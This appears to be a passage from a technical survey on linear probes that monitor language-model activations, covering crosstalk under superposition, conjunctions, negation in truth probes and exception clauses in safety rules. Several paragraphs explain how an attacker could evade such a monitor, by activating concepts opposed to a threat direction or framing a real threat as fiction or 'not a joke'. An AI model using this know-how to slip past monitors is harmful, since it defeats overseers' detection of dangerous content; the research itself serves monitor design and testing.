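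Long ANDs are also sensitive to the scale of the activation. Language models usually normalise activations between layers, and Vompa considers a common method that rescales each activation to a fixed length. This shrinks signal and crosstalk by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. But a present concept's reading falls in proportion to 1/√s as the number of active concepts, s, grows, while a linear readout's threshold stays fixed. With a threshold set for s = 50, a single concept's average reading falls to the threshold only when s reaches 200. An eight-way AND has its threshold at 7.5 out of 8, so its average reading reaches the threshold after falling just over 6%, at s = 57.

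### Applying a threshold to each concept first

If each concept has its own threshold, as in GAVEL, each has its own half-point margin for crosstalk, whereas in a rule that sums the concepts, all k of them share a single half-point margin. Separate thresholds also discard any crosstalk smaller than the margin, so small errors don't accumulate.

An eight-way AND misses a text only if at least one of the eight readings is wrong, which happens at most 8 × 3 = 24 times in a million. A text with all but one of the concepts causes a false alarm only if the reading for the absent concept is wrong, so the probability stays near three in a million however long the rule is. Adding the readings instead gives an error rate about 2,000 times as large. To be as reliable as a single concept, the eight-way sum would need eight times as many dimensions (32,768) or about an eighth as many active concepts.

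So a rule can be a threshold function and still be unsuitable for a linear readout. A weighted sum can compute an eight-way AND in principle, but at this level of crosstalk it will miss about one in sixteen of the texts it should catch.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the eight-way sum, texts that should trigger the rule score on average only 3.2 standard deviations above near misses. To limit false alarms to one in a thousand near misses, the threshold must be 3.1 standard deviations above the near-miss average, and the monitor would then miss nearly half of the texts it should catch.

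### Many tokens and many rules

If a monitor checks every token and the readout for each absent concept fires wrongly three times per million tokens, a monitor with 23 concepts, as in GAVEL, would produce about 70 such errors per million tokens. Most would do no harm if every rule required a second concept that is also absent.

Texts that contain one of a rule's two concepts are more of a problem. Suppose a threat is active throughout a 1,000-token passage of a crime novel, and the monitor has 20 rules that each combine a threat with a different second concept, none of which is present. Every token is a near miss for all 20 rules, which gives 20,000 chances for a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is about 14 if each rule adds its two readings, but 0.06 if each concept has its own threshold.

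These are averages, and the errors cluster because crosstalk depends entirely on which concepts are active. If the same 50 concepts stay active for 200 tokens, the reading has the same error at every token. Averaging scores over a passage therefore reduces crosstalk only if the active concepts change. Some passages will cause repeated false alarms, and most will cause none.

### Conjunctions as set intersections

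VSA research has an equivalent problem. The activation is the bundle of all active concepts, and the sum of the directions of a rule's concepts is another bundle. The dot product of the two bundles, divided by D, estimates how many concepts they share. An AND should fire when they share all k of the rule's concepts.

Clarkson and colleagues prove how many dimensions, D, such estimates require. Their Theorem 6 covers M pairs of sets, where the product of the two set sizes in each pair is at most N. If D is of order N log(M/δ), rounding each dot product to the nearest whole number gives the exact size of every intersection, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one text with s active concepts and M rules of k concepts each, N is s·k, so D must be of order s·k·log(M/δ).

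The margin formula gives the same result with an explicit constant. The chance that crosstalk moves a score by more than half a point in either direction is at most e^(−D/(8ks)), so D = 8ks ln(M/δ) is enough for M rules. With 50 active concepts, 100 rules of three concepts each and a 1% chance of any error, this is about 11,000 dimensions. If each rule has its own direction, going from 100 rules to 10,000 multiplies the number of dimensions by only 1.5, while doubling the number of concepts in every rule doubles it.

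Experiments confirm that the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to the number of vectors in a bundle. In *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) tested eleven VSAs. For each, they generated 1,000 random vectors, bundled between 2 and 50 of them, and tried to recover those by picking the vectors most similar to the bundle. They measured how many dimensions, up to 1,156, were needed to retrieve 99% of the bundled vectors correctly, and fitted a straight line relating dimensions to the number of bundled vectors for each VSA. Noise proportional to √(s/D) would produce such a line, because it stays constant when D grows in proportion to s.

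The slope depended on the VSA, with dense binary vectors needing the most dimensions and sparse binary vectors and vectors of complex numbers needing the fewest. In another test, Schlegel and colleagues kept the bundle at ten vectors and enlarged the collection they were drawn from. The collection could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions without loss of accuracy. If the same holds in a language model, the number of concepts active at once would limit a readout far more than the number the model can represent.

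### One text or every text

In the formulas so far, D grows in proportion to s, but in the earlier result from Garg and colleagues it grows almost as fast as s². They require one set of concept directions and one set of linear probes to read all m concepts to within a fixed error on every input with at most s active concepts. They show that D of order s² log m is enough and D of order (s²/log s)·log(m/s) is necessary.

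Both results are correct because one covers typical inputs and the other covers every input. Crosstalk from s concepts is a sum of s overlaps, each typically about 1/√D in size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is about √(s/D), so keeping it below ½ requires D to grow in proportion to s. If they all have the same sign, the total is about s/√D, and keeping it below ½ requires D to grow in proportion to s². A text chosen without regard to the directions almost always has overlaps with mixed signs. But some sets of s concepts have overlaps that all share a sign, and a guarantee for every input must cover them.

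Thomas and colleagues' sufficient condition is a worst-case guarantee of this kind. If no overlap between two concept directions exceeds 1/(2s), the halfway threshold works for every set of up to s concepts. Random directions satisfy this condition once D is of order s² log m. Vompa instead fixes the set of active concepts before drawing the random directions, and finds that D of order s log m is enough to read all m concepts correctly with high probability.

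The lower bound of Garg and colleagues is the more surprising half because it applies to any concept directions and probe vectors, including fitted probes. The table of every probe's response to every concept has rank at most D, and a low-rank table with 1s along its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. They apply this to every sufficiently large group of concepts to show that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2s other concepts. At least s of those responses have the same sign, so the probe gives a wrong reading on a text that activates those s concepts.

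The bound applies only when all m concepts must be readable, so it doesn't rule out good probes for a few chosen concepts. A model could in principle keep a few directions free of crosstalk, although a monitor's designer usually can't control whether it does.

Worst cases matter for safety because someone trying to evade a monitor can choose the background. Suppose D = 4,096 and the model represents 100,000 concepts. The nine concepts whose directions are most opposed to the threat direction have a combined overlap of about −0.5, so activating them lowers the average reading of a real threat to the threshold. For an eight-way sum, three well-chosen concepts are enough. An attacker would still have to find such concepts and write a text that activates them, but could do so by trial and error with access to the monitor's decisions.

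Garg and colleagues also prove that their lower bound holds when concepts are binary and a probe only has to classify each one as present or absent. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't significantly improve capacity. An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores, so if a threshold on its output separates texts with the concept from texts without it, some threshold on the original score does too.

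This limit also applies to the first stage of a monitor with one threshold per concept, since each reading is still linear. Separate thresholds stop errors from accumulating across a rule, but they don't remove the worst-case dependence on s².

### Decoders that use all the readings together

Nonlinear decoders can avoid the s² requirement by identifying all the active concepts together. The classical method, from compressed sensing, looks for the combination of concept directions that adds up to the activation and whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it can exactly recover every set of s concepts if D is of order s log(m/s).

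*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear recovery for a million concepts (m), of which 100 are active (s). It estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and notes that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. The formulas behind these estimates omit constants, so they indicate only the scale of the difference. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about 2s ln(m/s) dimensions, which would be roughly 1,840 here, still well below 4,096.

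VSA researchers use a simpler nonlinear decoder called explaining away. It reads every concept linearly, subtracts the directions of those that appear to be present, and reads each concept again with less crosstalk. But if many of the first readings are wrong, the subtraction adds noise. One remedy is to subtract only the most confident detection, update the other readings, and repeat.

*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compares ten decoders on sequences of symbols stored in a single vector. Combining explaining away with an optimisation method like that used in compressed sensing raised the best reported capacity from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for small sets of symbols, and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. These decoders need more computation than a single pass of linear readings.

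The finding that an activation function hardly helps concerns yes-or-no decisions, whereas the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, with two concepts stored as x₁ − x₂, measures how accurately a decoder estimates the value of x₁. If each concept is present with probability p, a ReLU explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance of x₁, which is 89% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 1%. The best linear estimate explains 50%. But a linear readout that fires when x₁ − x₂ > ½ makes exactly the same yes-or-no decisions as the ReLU followed by a threshold.

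The ReLU does matter once a rule combines readings. Suppose a second number likewise stores x₃ − x₄, and a monitor should fire on x₁ OR x₃. A text with x₁ and x₄ gives the pair (1, −1), and a text with x₂ and x₃ gives (−1, 1). The monitor should fire on both, but not on an empty text, which gives (0, 0). Because (0, 0) is halfway between the other two pairs, any weighted sum that exceeds a threshold for both also exceeds it for the empty text. Applying a threshold to each number first gives the right answer for all three. Superposition can therefore make even an OR of two concepts impossible for a linear readout, although each concept is readable on these texts.

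### Correlated directions and fitted probes

When related concepts have similar directions, the crosstalk between them has a consistent sign, so it doesn't cancel. This is especially harmful to a sum, because a shared error grows with the number of concepts, k, rather than with √k as independent errors do. Suppose all eight concepts in a rule have a cosine similarity of 0.07 with a background concept such as formal tone. When the tone is present, each reading rises by only 0.07, which a separate threshold on each reading easily tolerates. But the sum rises by 0.56, which puts the average near miss above the sum's threshold.

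A fitted probe can remove this kind of error by being perpendicular to the formal-tone direction, just as the earlier threat probe was perpendicular to the payment direction. Each concept a probe cancels uses up one of the D dimensions, and the probe vector must become longer to keep the target's reading at 1, which amplifies crosstalk from the concepts it doesn't cancel.

Cancelling a concept has little effect on a probe unless that concept closely resembles the probe's target. If the two have cosine similarity ρ, cancelling makes the probe longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). The probe becomes 2% longer at ρ = 0.2 and 2.3 times as long at ρ = 0.9, which might be the similarity between a threat and a stern warning. At ρ = 0.9, the error for a single concept rises from three in a million to 2.4%. In a related result, Garg and colleagues show that if all concept vectors and probe vectors have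 lengths close to 1, accurate linear reading requires different concepts' vectors to be nearly perpendicular.

Cancelling works best when a limited number of concepts cause most of the crosstalk. Suppose a fitted eight-way readout cancels the overlaps among its own concepts and with the 1,000 most common background concepts, leaving only ten of the active concepts uncancelled. With 4,096 dimensions, the probe vectors become about 15% longer, and the error falls from 5.5% to about 0.1%, which is still about 40 times the error with separate thresholds and no fitting.

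Fitting linear probes hardly helps when crosstalk comes evenly from many more concepts than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues calculate the gain for m uncorrelated, equally variable concepts whose directions are spread evenly through D dimensions. Replacing the concepts' own directions with the best linear probes divides the mean squared error by m/D. But the best probe is the concept's own direction multiplied by D/m, so it reduces the error only by shrinking the estimates, and every decision stays the same if the threshold is rescaled to match. Kleyko and colleagues also found that adjusting the readout for expected correlations substantially improved capacity mainly when the set of symbols was small.

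A fitted probe also depends on the combinations of concepts in its training data. If threats always occur with angry language there, canceling the anger direction doesn't improve the fit, and the probe may even use that direction as evidence of a threat. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations by withholding some combinations during training. For up to 500 concepts, linear probes were 83% accurate on the withheld combinations. A nonlinear decoder that learned the concept directions from data reached 92%, and one given the true directions reached about 97%.

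The learned decoder lost its advantage in larger simulations because the directions it learned became inaccurate. With 5,000 concepts, their cosine similarity to the true directions was only about 0.25. The low dimension requirements of nonlinear decoding therefore assume that the concept directions are known, but a monitor's designer knows them for some concepts at best.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, the learned nonlinear decoder averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes averaged 95.6% over eight text-classification tasks whose test texts were similar to the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so they could not measure how much accuracy either method loses on combinations missing from its training data.

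## Why is NOT harder in language than in logic?

In logic, NOT only flips the sign of a concept's weight and shifts the threshold, and a negated concept adds no more crosstalk than any other. This assumes that xᵢ = 0 covers every text to which concept i doesn't apply, but there are two kinds of such text. The concept may be absent, as bombs are from a soup recipe, or denied, as in a notice that reads "do not build a bomb". A probe trained to detect "bomb" by comparing texts about bombs with texts about other things may give the notice a high score. It would then flag refusals and warnings, which are how a well-behaved model responds to a request for a bomb.

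### Absence and denial

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured how much the two cases differ. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that evoke a concept as positive examples and similar prompts that omit it as negative ones. They then applied the probes to prompts that forbid the model to mention the concept, and kept only those the model obeyed.

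The probes still detected the forbidden concept. When activations were averaged over all tokens, their output (on a scale from 0 to 1) was up to 0.63 higher than for prompts without the concept. It stayed high through nearly all layers and was close to its level for prompts that mention the concept directly. At the last token alone, the increase peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers.

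An average over all tokens includes the forbidden word, which could explain part of the effect. But prompts that forbade a description of the concept without naming it also raised the output, by up to 0.53. The results suggest that a monitor that averages over tokens is more likely to register a negated concept as present. Yet McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging was the best pooling method when training data were scarce.

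Ramnauth and Scassellati studied only instructions not to mention something, which differ from statements that something is not so. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on such statements, using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is (not) an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right continuation for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs, but late attention layers, which promote words commonly associated with the subject, often cancelled the shift. Switching off those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

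Zhou and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process the word "not". The models partly suppress the negated concept, but mostly construct a new representation for the whole phrase. The vector for "not gas", for example, promotes liquids and solids. Negation therefore adds a representation that a monitor could read as a separate concept, rather than simply removing the concept direction from the activation, as setting xᵢ to 0 would, or reversing it.

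A designer could then replace "bomb" with "bomb AND NOT denied", which is a threshold function. This works if "denied" refers to the bomb rather than to something else in the text, and if denial always makes the text safe. Advice about guns shows how the second condition can fail:

| Advice | As written | With "do not" in front |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gun loaded | Harmful | Safe |
| Lock the gun away | Safe | Harmful |

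The advice is harmful when the sentence names a dangerous action without negation or a safe action with negation. This is an XOR of "dangerous action" and "negation", so no weighted sum of the two can identify harmful advice. A linear readout can detect it in all four cases only if the model has already computed what the sentence recommends.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether models do this, using matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models. It scored how consistently each model's activations separated the two versions. Replacing the negation word with a meaningless marker lowered the scores of models that had separated them well, which indicates that those models were using the negation. It did not lower the scores of models whose representations were already inconsistent. In a talk on the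 work, Agarwal (2025) described layers that respond to both versions the same way.

### Truth probes on negated statements

Researchers have studied negation in most detail with probes for truth, because simple factual statements are clearly true or false. The problem has the same structure as the advice about guns. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are true, while "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Australia" are false. A statement is true when either the city and country match or the sentence contains "not", but not both.

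In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared 1,496 statements of this kind about cities with their negations. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets, so a probe that scored true affirmative statements high would score true negated ones low. The two directions were perpendicular in somewhat later layers and aligned in still later ones.

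Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then

a = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for that type of statement, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so in these data t_P records whether the city and country match.

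Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. A probe that learns the first direction and meets negated statements separates true from false by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets negated statements backwards. If they have equal length, it does no better than chance on those statements, and if t_G is longer, it classifies them correctly. These three cases correspond to the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw.

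Measurements on a newer model fit this account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities, then tested it on the negated versions. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. In layers 4 to 10, the probe was almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, t_G explained the larger share, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

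The choice of layer may also explain part of an earlier result. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on eight Llama models, using affirmative statements about six topics, and tested the probes on the negations of those statements.

| Models | Topics on which probes beat chance on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
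| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their chat or instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That is plausible, but they tested each model at only one layer, the one that separated true from false most clearly. For the two Llama-3.1-8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong. A deeper layer might have done better. They also set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

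Training on both affirmative and negated statements helps at any size. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It also gave directions with more influence on the model's behaviour. They added a direction computed from average activations while LLaMA-2-70B processed false statements, and measured how far the model moved towards judging them true. On a scale where 1 means the model judges them true as confidently as it does real truths, the shift was 0.58 when the direction came from affirmative statements alone and 0.81 when it came from both kinds.

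A probe might also succeed by detecting how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. Negated statements help rule this out. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements but −0.63 for the negated ones, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector that estimates t_G from both affirmative and negated statements. According to Bürger's summary, the detector identified lies in 52 realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The conference slides give 93.8% for the final version.

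*Social Priors* (2026) applies the same method to the larger Qwen3-32B, using four training sets of 354 statements each, two affirmative and two negated. The resulting direction has an area under the curve of 1.0 within both the affirmative and the negated statements. But a monitor has to use one threshold for both kinds, and both areas would be 1.0 even if each kind needed a different threshold. On 200 new statements, the median area across 15 models, some of them fine-tuned, was 0.96, but the median detection rate was only 50% at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, and 76% at one that allowed 5%.

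A truth probe with a single threshold also cannot represent a statement that is neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models and found that two-way probes often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence. Probes with three classes did much better. For a safety concept, the corresponding classes would be asserted, denied and absent.

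### Statements joined by AND and OR

Truth probes transfer more easily to conjunctions. Poulis and colleagues found that a layer 25 probe trained on single facts also worked well on sentences that assert two such facts, for example that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated single statements in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. The probes beat chance on both, but did better on conjunctions for three of the six topics.

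These results don't show that the model had computed the AND or the OR. Suppose the activation held only the sum of the two facts' truth values. The score would be 2 when both facts are true, 1 when one is and 0 when neither is. Every true conjunction would then rank above every false one, and likewise for disjunctions, so AUROC would be perfect on each set. But a sentence with one true fact would score 1 with either connective, although it should count as false with "and" and as true with "or". A single threshold would therefore misjudge all such sentences with one of the two connectives. Testing conjunctions and disjunctions together with a single threshold would show whether the model had processed the connective.

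Counting is harder, as expected from threshold logic. "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" is false if the count is above or below two, so a weighted sum of the five facts needs two thresholds. Poulis and colleagues found that even a probe trained on such sentences reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and one trained on sentences about two cities reached 0.57. Performance began to fall with lists of three cities.

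The wording around a statement can also change the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for single facts, negations and conjunctions became almost perpendicular to the original ones in many layers. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the directions may be more stable in larger models, but a designer should still test a probe on the kinds of prompts it will be used on.

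### Exception clauses

Many safety rules use NOT for an exception, as in harmful AND NOT fictional. The detector for the exception then has as much influence on the alarms as the detector for the harm, but its errors have the opposite effect. The monitor raises a false alarm when this detector misses a piece of fiction, and fails to raise a justified one when the detector wrongly labels a real threat as fiction.

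Suppose 100,000 messages include 100 real threats and 2,000 fictional ones, and the harm detector flags 95% of each and nothing else. Suppose also that the fiction detector's errors don't depend on whether the harm detector flags a message. The second and third rows of the table use the detection rates of the truth direction in *Social Priors*, as an example of what a good linear probe can do on new data.

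| Fiction detector | Real threats flagged | Fictional threats flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Detects 50% of fiction, with 1% false positives | 94 | 950 | 9% |
| Detects 76% of fiction, with 5% false positives | 90 | 456 | 17% |
| Detects 95% of fiction, with 5% false positives | 90 | 95 | 49% |

The exception removes most of the false alarms in the third row, but it also makes the detector miss five real threats. Five alarms in six are still false because fictional threats are 20 times as common as real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to recognise about 95% of fiction.

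Each further exception suppresses more real alarms. Suppose a rule exempts fiction, news, jokes and seven other categories, and the detector for each category wrongly fires on 5% of real threats, independently of the others. The rule then keeps only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the real threats that the harm detector found.

An attacker can also exploit the exception by framing a real threat as a story. If the fiction detector responds to such threats as it does to real stories, the detector in the third row suppresses 76% of them, and the monitor catches 23 out of 100 instead of 90. When missed threats are the greater danger, the exception therefore needs a strict threshold, even though this causes more false alarms.

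Extortion notes often contain phrases such as "this is not a joke". If a rule has an exception for jokes and the joke detector responds to the mention of a joke, that phrase stops the rule from flagging the note. A test set for an exception should therefore include texts that explicitly negate the exempted concept.

The effect of a detected exception also depends on how the monitor combines its readings. If each concept has its own threshold, a detected exception stops the rule from firing. In a single weighted sum, it only lowers the score, and strong readings on other concepts can outweigh it. For example, the threat rule from the first section fires above 1.5. A vivid threat from a fictional villain, with a threat reading of 1.5 and a payment reading of 1.2, scores 1.7 even after the monitor subtracts 1 for fiction, so the rule still fires.

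### Negation as projection

Search engines that represent words and documents as vectors face a similar problem with queries such as "rock NOT music". Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed a geometric solution. To form "a NOT b", subtract from a the part that lies along b:

a NOT b = a − (a·b/|b|²)b

The result is perpendicular to b. Suppose "rock" is (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate stands for geology and the second for music. Removing the music component leaves (0.6, 0), which points only towards geology. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) illustrates the method with the same query.

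Projection removes related meanings along with the unwanted word. According to *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Widdows and Peters showed in 2003 that excluding "lawsuit" by projection also removed documents that use related legal terms, which a Boolean search excluding only that word would have kept. In a later experiment by Basile, Caputo and Semeraro, making a query perpendicular to one irrelevant document improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 10.8%.

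Linguists have objected that this removes too much. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) cites the argument that "not red" is still a colour, so it should stay fairly similar to "red". Zhou and colleagues' finding that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids supports the objection, at least for the two language models they examined.

Projection has a more basic limitation for a monitor. It makes a readout ignore a concept, but an exception has to lower the score. If the threat and fiction directions are perpendicular and have length 1, "threat NOT fiction" is just the threat direction, which gives a threat a score of 1 with or without fiction. The rule needs a negative weight on fiction instead. The fitted probes in earlier sections used projection to cancel crosstalk. Projection works better in search because search engines usually compare directions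 and ignore length, so a document that is half about something else scores 0.71 instead of 1. But any unrelated topic would lower the score just as much.

The full scheme comes from quantum logic, in which each concept is a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. NOT gives every vector perpendicular to the subspace. AND gives the intersection of two subspaces, and OR gives their span, which is every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other.

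These operations don't obey the rules of Boolean logic. In a plane, let "threat" be the horizontal line, "payment" the vertical line and "extortion" the diagonal between them. The span of threat and payment is the whole plane, so

extortion AND (threat OR payment) = extortion.

Boolean logic has a distributive law, which allows us to rewrite the left side as

(extortion AND threat) OR (extortion AND payment).

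But the diagonal meets each of the other lines only at the origin, so both bracketed expressions contain only the zero vector, and so does their span. The two versions of the rule are equivalent in Boolean logic, but as monitors, one detects extortion and the other detects nothing.

The span is also too broad to represent OR. Every vector in the plane belongs to "threat OR payment", including the direction of any other concept stored there. This OR isn't a linear readout either, because measuring how much of an activation lies in the span requires the length of a projection, which involves squares.

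The distributive law holds if the directions that span each concept all come from a single set of perpendicular axes. With one direction per concept, such a set can represent at most D concepts, so the law fails once a model uses superposition to store more.

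## When does the model compute the combination itself?

One weighted sum of separate concept directions can't implement an XOR, a list of unrelated rules or the rule about gun advice. All of these become linear if the model has already computed the right ANDs and stored each one along its own direction. In theory, one layer can compute ANDs for a huge number of concept pairs at once, and even an untrained layer does so to some extent. But these ANDs are noisy when many concepts are active, and a monitor's ability to read them doesn't show that the model uses them.

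### What one hidden layer adds

Once a ReLU has computed a AND b as ReLU(a + b − 1), XOR is a weighted sum of three values:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

The right-hand side is 0 when neither concept is present, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. If the model also stores a direction for "payment and log entry together", a linear readout could therefore find payments without log entries and log entries without payments.

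Pairwise ANDs also make lists of rules linear. The sum (a AND b) + (c AND d) is 1 for the extortion note and the phishing email, and 0 for the comedian's sketch and the checkout page. The rule "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" becomes linear too. If n of the five facts are true, both facts are true in n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Then 3n minus twice the number of those pairs is 4 when n = 2 and at most 3 otherwise.

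Every Boolean formula over k concepts equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the concepts and their ANDs. Some formulas need the AND of all k concepts, which is ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)). Minsky and Papert's theorem implies that parity is one of these formulas.

The simplest network uses one neuron to compute the AND of each pair of concepts. The 23 concepts in GAVEL form only 253 pairs, but 100,000 concepts form about five billion, far more than there are neurons in a layer. A model must therefore either compute ANDs for only a few of the pairs or use the same neurons for many of them.

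### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues call the task of computing the AND of every pair "universal AND", and describe a layer that does it with far fewer neurons than pairs. In the easiest case, each concept has its own input, which is exactly 0 or 1. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the concepts, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it outputs 0 unless at least two concepts in its subset are active.
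3. To read a AND b, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both a and b.

If a and b are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only a is active, a neuron outputs more than 0 only if its subset contains another active concept.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron connects to each concept with probability 1/16. A concept then has about 256 neurons, two concepts share about 16, and three concepts share about one. The table shows typical results when three concepts are active.

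| Active concepts | Outputs of the 16 neurons connected to a and b | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | Fifteen 1s and one 2 | 1.06 |
| a, c and d | Two 1s and fourteen 0s | 0.13 |
| c, d and e | Almost always all 0s | 0.01 |

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer in each case. With 1,000 concepts, the same 4,096 neurons serve 499,500 pairs.

The example fails when a is active along with nine concepts other than b, because the average is then about 9/16, which is above the threshold. Using more neurons and connecting each to a smaller fraction of the concepts fixes this. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√D, where D is the number of neurons. Two concepts then share about log⁴m neurons regardless of D, while the number that three concepts share shrinks as D grows.

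They state three different bounds on the number of neurons:

| What the network computes | Neurons needed, up to constants and log factors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, with a separate input for each concept | 1/ε², so only a power of log m | Fixed s; error below ε on every input |
| All pairwise ANDs, with inputs in superposition | √m/ε² | Fixed s; suitably chosen concept directions |
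| A deep circuit that holds m values at each step | m^(2/3)s² | At most s values active at every step; all but a negligible fraction of inputs |

The log factors can be large. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound includes a factor of log⁸m, which is about 25 billion for a million concepts. Using one neuron per pair of concepts would take 500 billion neurons.

The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) instead of √m for pairwise ANDs with inputs in superposition. The two don't conflict, because m^(2/3) is the weaker claim, but the random subsets described above seem to need the larger number. Each neuron must estimate every concept in its subset from overlapping directions. With connection probability p, the subset has about pm concepts, and their combined crosstalk is about √(spm/D). Since p is close to 1/√D, this stays below 1 only when D is at least about (sm)^(2/3). The √m theorem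 guarantees only that suitable directions and weights exist, and other constructions can avoid this crosstalk.

In a deep circuit, errors from one step would feed into the next and grow. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the errors. The factor of s² limits this result's usefulness. For a million concepts with 50 active, m^(2/3)s² is 25 million, or 25 neurons per concept. Even without the log factors, the construction saves neurons for a million concepts only if fewer than ten are active. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

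### Untrained layers

A layer can make ANDs readable even if its weights are random. Theorem 3 of Hänni and colleagues concerns a layer of ReLUs with no bias, whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The readout for a AND b is the average output of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign, minus the average output of the neurons whose weights for a and b have opposite signs.

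Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If only a is active, the sign of b's weight makes no difference, so both groups output 0.40 on average and the difference between them is 0. If a and b are both active, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the other. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, and the readout scales the difference of 0.47 up to 1. Other active concepts add noise to both groups, but they don't change the average difference when a or b is absent.

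With s fixed, the number of neurons again grows only with powers of log m. The method also works when the inputs are in superposition, because random weights act on nearly perpendicular directions almost as they do on separate inputs. According to a corollary, a layer of D neurons can then handle a number of concepts that grows as any fixed power of D.

### Crosstalk among pairs

If s concepts are active, then s(s − 1)/2 pairs are active too, or roughly s²/2. Each active pair adds crosstalk to the readings of the other pairs.

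This is easiest to calculate for a layer that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, which is the case that gave Hänni and colleagues the idea for their proof. Suppose again that the entries of every concept direction are +1 or −1 at random. Squaring each entry of the activation gives s plus twice the sum of the products vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ over all active pairs, where ⊙ is VSA binding (entry-by-entry multiplication). Each product is itself a random vector of +1s and −1s, so every pair has its own direction. After subtracting s and halving, the result is a bundle of all the active pairs, and the noise in each reading is

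√(s(s − 1)/(2D)) ≈ 0.7s/√D

With D = 4,096 and ten active concepts, there are 45 active pairs and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The margin of 0.5 is almost five standard deviations, so about one reading in a million is wrong. With 50 active concepts, there are 1,225 active pairs and the standard deviation rises to about 0.55, which is larger than the margin, so 18% of readings are wrong.

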